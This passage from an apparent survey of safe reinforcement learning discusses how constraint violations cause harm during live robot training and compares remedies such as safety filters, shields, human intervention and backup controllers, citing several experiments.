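A policy can also violate constraints on hardware after training ends. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) reports 10.04 constraint violations per second when a policy from safe reinforcement learning ran on a real humanoid robot. A filter that corrected the policy's commands cut the rate to 0.80. These violations happened in deployment, so they don't measure the consequences of live training, but they show that a constraint used in training may guarantee little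 on a physical robot.

### How harm grows with the excess

Take two runs of ten episodes with a limit of 25. In run A, nine episodes cost 26 and one costs 16. In run B, nine cost 20 and one costs 70. Both runs average exactly 25, but the harm they do depends on the harm function:

| Harm | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Signed excess (linear) | 0 | 0 |
| Positive excess only | 9 | 45 |
| Square of the positive excess | 9 | 2,025 |
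| One unit for each episode above 60 | 0 | 1 |
| One unit for each episode above 25 | 9 | 1 |

With linear harm, safe episodes offset unsafe ones and the two runs are equally good. With quadratic harm, run B is 225 times worse than run A, because almost all the harm comes from one episode. With threshold harm, the ranking depends on the threshold. If a part breaks only above 60, run A is harmless. If every breach of the limit does the same damage, run A is nine times worse than run B.

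A single robot can have several harm functions. The time Minitaur loses standing back up grows linearly with the number of falls, and 100 falls cost it at least 20 minutes. A broken motor is closer to threshold harm, and later careful episodes don't repair it. Longer training also raises the risk of irreversible harm. If each episode has a 0.1% chance of a permanent accident, the chance of at least one in 1,000 episodes is 63%.

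Harm usually depends on what happens in an episode, while the strong violation depends on the policy's expected cost, so the two can differ. In the two-action example, a run that cycles between p = 0.25 and p = 0.75 takes the risky action in half of its episodes, and so does a steady run at p = 0.5. If every risky action does the same harm, the two runs do equal harm on average, even though only the cycling run has any strong violation. The cycling run does more harm if the effects of risky actions build up when they come close together, as when a part heats up and has no time to cool. The chance of ten risky episodes in a row is about 0.1% at p = 0.5 but 5.6% at p = 0.75.

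Zuo and colleagues mention two settings where they think harm from violations can't average out. In power-grid regulation, repeated violations cause mechanical or thermal stress, and in automated anaesthesia, a few severe violations could do irreversible harm. They use these hypothetical examples to motivate their choice of measure, and did not run experiments on power grids or patients.

### What the applications measured

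In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to set the output of a simulated 320-megawatt nuclear reactor design. The agent had to follow changing demand while keeping one temperature in the secondary cooling circuit above a minimum and another below a maximum. Repeated large temperature swings can make components fail. The multipliers started at zero and changed more slowly than the policy, so the early policies simply followed demand and broke the temperature constraints.

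A detailed simulation of one change in power takes days to compute, so Sun and colleagues trained the agent for 21,600 episodes on a fast approximation. In 30 test episodes, the trained agent broke a constraint 0.15% of the time, compared with 0.33% for the best of five fixed multipliers. These figures exclude violations from early in training, which appear only in the training curves. The multipliers could rise but never fall, which prevents cycling but leaves no way to correct a multiplier that grows too large.

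The team then ran an agent trained on the approximation in the detailed simulator. When a temperature neared its limit, the agent's actions oscillated and made other parts of the simulated plant unstable. Sun and colleagues suspect the approximation missed how sharply reactor power responds to abrupt changes, because its data contained only smooth ones. On a real plant, these oscillations could have added to the wear that the temperature limits were meant to prevent.

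The driving evidence also comes from simulation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization*, Wen, Duan and colleagues (2020) used a version of CPO in which four cars explored in parallel. The cars travelled at 50 km/h on a road 3 metres wide and stayed in their lane throughout training in all five runs. With PPO and no constraint, the car left the lane several times. None of the methods had a slowly learned multiplier, so the comparison doesn't show how primal-dual training would have performed.

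In a second task, three cars crossed an intersection. A collision added 50 to the risk, and the limit on expected risk was 5, so a policy at the limit could still crash in roughly one episode out of ten. PPO's risk of about 30 likewise corresponds to about six crashes in ten episodes. This limit would be far too loose for live training, even if every policy met it.

The Minitaur robot was trained in the real world with a learned multiplier. The constraint limited its body's tilt to 15 degrees forwards or backwards and 30 degrees sideways. On flat ground, the robot learned to walk forwards and backwards in about 1.5 hours. Two of the three runs needed no manual reset, and the third needed two because the robot got stuck in a corner. Training on a soft mattress and on doormats took 20 to 30 manual resets.

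An earlier live experiment, *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), relied heavily on manual resets, and its conclusion identifies the lack of a safety layer as an obstacle to training bigger robots. Ha and colleagues put the number of interventions in that experiment in the hundreds. The multiplier doesn't account for all of the improvement, because their own system also switched between walking directions to keep the robot inside its training area.

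The number of manual resets also doesn't measure violations, because Minitaur had a controller for standing up by itself, and a run without resets may still include falls. Ha and colleagues compared the number of falls only in simulation, where the agent fell about 40 times with a learned multiplier and over 100 times without a safety constraint. A fixed penalty led to even fewer falls, but only after tuning.

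*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical guarantee that, if the initial policy is safe, the constraint holds with high probability throughout training. It also reports tests on a humanoid and a small drone, but both ran policies transferred directly from simulation, so the tests don't show whether the guarantee would hold during training on real robots.

### Correcting unsafe actions

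Designers can also add protection outside the optimiser. A safety layer, or safety filter, sits between the policy and the environment. If the policy proposes action u in state x, a typical filter replaces it with the closest safe action ũ:

minimise ‖ũ − u‖² subject to s(x, ũ) ≤ 0.

The designer needs to know enough about the system to write down the function s, which defines the safe actions. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) uses an approximate model of the system and a bound on the model's error. Its filter looks several steps ahead and accepts an action only if a safe continuation exists for every error within the bound. Simpler layers check only the next step, so they may accept a speed that leaves a car too little room to brake later.

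The guarantee fails if the model's real error exceeds the bound. It also fails if an episode starts in a state that has no safe continuation, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use the filter to reject such starting states. The policy can also chatter, meaning that it repeatedly pushes against the constraint and the filter repeatedly stops it, which makes the movement jerky. In their experiments, training with the filter reduced chattering and eliminated training violations.

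A filter changes what the agent can learn from its data. Suppose that safe steering commands run from −1 to 1. The filter changes proposals of 1.5 and 3 to 1, so both earn the same reward and the data give the agent no reason to prefer 1.5 to 3. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each correction. If the penalty is 0.1 times the squared correction, the penalties for the two proposals are 0.025 and 0.4, which gives the agent a reason to move towards the safe range.

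Aliasing does more damage when the algorithm computes gradients through the filter than when it treats the filter as part of the environment. But Markgraf and colleagues found that, with suitable penalties, the first approach could match or beat the second.

The designer must also choose which action to record. PPO learns from actions selected by its own policy, so it has to record the proposed action, with the reward and next state that followed the corrected action. An off-policy algorithm can record the corrected action instead. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also describes recording both actions, with a penalty on the proposed one.

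Filtering need not lower the agent's final reward, as *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves, but the agent has to adapt to the filter. In the experiments of *FAITH* (2026), which learns its filter, the return fell when the policy didn't train through the filter. Safety also fell slightly, possibly because the policy proposed more unsafe actions and filled the stored data with them. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces interference by correcting actions that approach a constraint boundary but not those that move away from it.

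### Shields and a multiplier that never rises

A shield either gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses or overrides an unsafe choice afterwards. The designer needs rules that identify the unsafe actions in every state, and an error in the rules or the underlying model can let an unsafe action through. When the agent chooses from a list of permitted actions, the recorded action always matches the executed one, but the data contain nothing about the forbidden actions.

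A shield can also keep the multiplier from rising. In the two-action example, suppose a shield permits the risky action only if the average cost so far, including the new episode, stays at or below 0.5. With λ = 0, the agent learns to propose the risky action every time, and the shield lets every second proposal through. The measured cost never exceeds the limit, so λ stays at 0. If someone removed the shield, the cost would rise from 0.5 to 1.

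*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) studies monitors that step in when a system approaches danger, and warns that training with them always carries a risk that the agent will come to depend on them. A designer can keep the monitors in place after training, or have the multiplier update use the cost of the proposed actions, which in the two-action example would make λ rise and teach the agent to hold back. The second option is easy when an episode has one action. In a longer task, the designer can't observe what would have happened after a blocked action and has to substitute a prediction or a penalty.

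### Human intervention

People can recognise hazards that no model describes. Saunders and colleagues had a person watch an agent play Atari games for 4.5 hours and replace every action that would have caused a catastrophe. Each time, the agent received a penalty instead of its reward. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over. The researchers invented the catastrophes for the test, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong.

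The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where catastrophes were more varied, it reduced deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, but the agent still found situations that the Blocker misjudged. As an agent learns, it also reaches situations that the person never labelled, so the Blocker may need further supervision.

Human intervention works only if the environment is slow enough for a person to react and a last-moment correction can prevent the harm. It also takes a lot of labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate that their method would need years of human time for some other Atari games. The agent receives a penalty in place of the catastrophe, so it never sees what the blocked action leads to.

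### Backup controllers

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained four-legged robots with a backup controller that takes over for several steps instead of correcting a single action. It takes control when the robot enters a state the designer has defined as dangerous, such as one in which the robot tilts too far. The learning policy regains control only if a simplified model of the robot's motion predicts no dangerous states in the next w steps under that policy.

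The method therefore needs a capable backup controller, a well-chosen set of dangerous states and a reasonably accurate model. If any of these is poor, the backup may act too late or return control too early. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds that the two controllers can work against each other and leave the agent stuck near the edge of the safe region.

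In simulation, Yang and colleagues varied the prediction length w while a robot learned to walk with its feet close together:

| Steps predicted | Falls | Steps under backup control | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 10 | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 20 | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |

Looking 20 steps ahead cut falls by 63% and lowered the average reward only slightly. Widening the set of dangerous states was less efficient. The widest set reduced falls from 335 to 275 but lowered the reward from 1,575 to 677.

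The team also trained a 12.7 kg robot live. It didn't fall during 45 minutes of learning an energy-efficient gait or 29 minutes of learning to walk with its feet close together. It fell fewer than five times during 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs. The team had already trained the balancing policy in simulation, so the live training fine-tuned it.

The robot fell rarely in the balancing task partly because the learning policy had little control over it. The backup controller was in charge for about 82.5% of the steps at first and 67.5% at the end. Whenever the backup controller acted, the algorithm recorded the learning policy's proposed action and subtracted 1 from the reward. The penalty teaches the policy to avoid takeovers, but the movement recorded with the proposed action comes from the backup controller.

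### Is the information worth the harm?

Some violations may be worth tolerating. As described earlier, an agent without prior knowledge can't identify every hazard in advance, and preventing every mistake can make an agent too cautious to learn. Accepting a few falls may be reasonable if each one delays training by only 12 seconds.

Yang and colleagues saw the effect of excessive caution when they tested their backup rule on a real robot against Recovery RL, an earlier method that uses a learned predictor of danger. In the task of walking with the feet close together, neither method led to a fall before the first policy update, but Recovery RL used its backup controller in 75.6% of the steps, compared with 6.8% for the new rule. They attribute this to the predictor's training in simulation, which used a policy that sought out violations and made the predictor too pessimistic about an ordinary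 policy.

The argument from information applies only to violations that teach the agent something. In the noise-free two-action example, the algorithm is given the exact cost of both actions from the start, so the violations caused by its cycling multiplier provide no new information about hazards.

An agent may also forget what it learns from a violation. In one of the Pong tests, a person first blocked the agent's catastrophes. Afterwards, the agent could cause them but received large penalties when it did. It learned to avoid most of them but never stopped causing them completely. Saunders and colleagues found that it kept forgetting how bad they were and had to cause new ones to relearn this.

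Much of the same information is available without live violations. A supervisor that blocks dangerous actions labels them without letting them take place. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that a filter's correction identifies an unsafe proposed action before any violation, and that the size of the correction indicates how unsafe the action was. Recorded accidents and simulated crashes can show what happens after a mistake.

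Simulation can't replace all live experience. Ha and colleagues trained their robot on a mattress and doormats partly because such surfaces are hard to simulate. The power-plant approximation missed behaviour that appeared in the detailed simulator. Saunders and colleagues think that simulating people accurately is infeasible for many tasks, and that tasks involving people are the most safety-critical.
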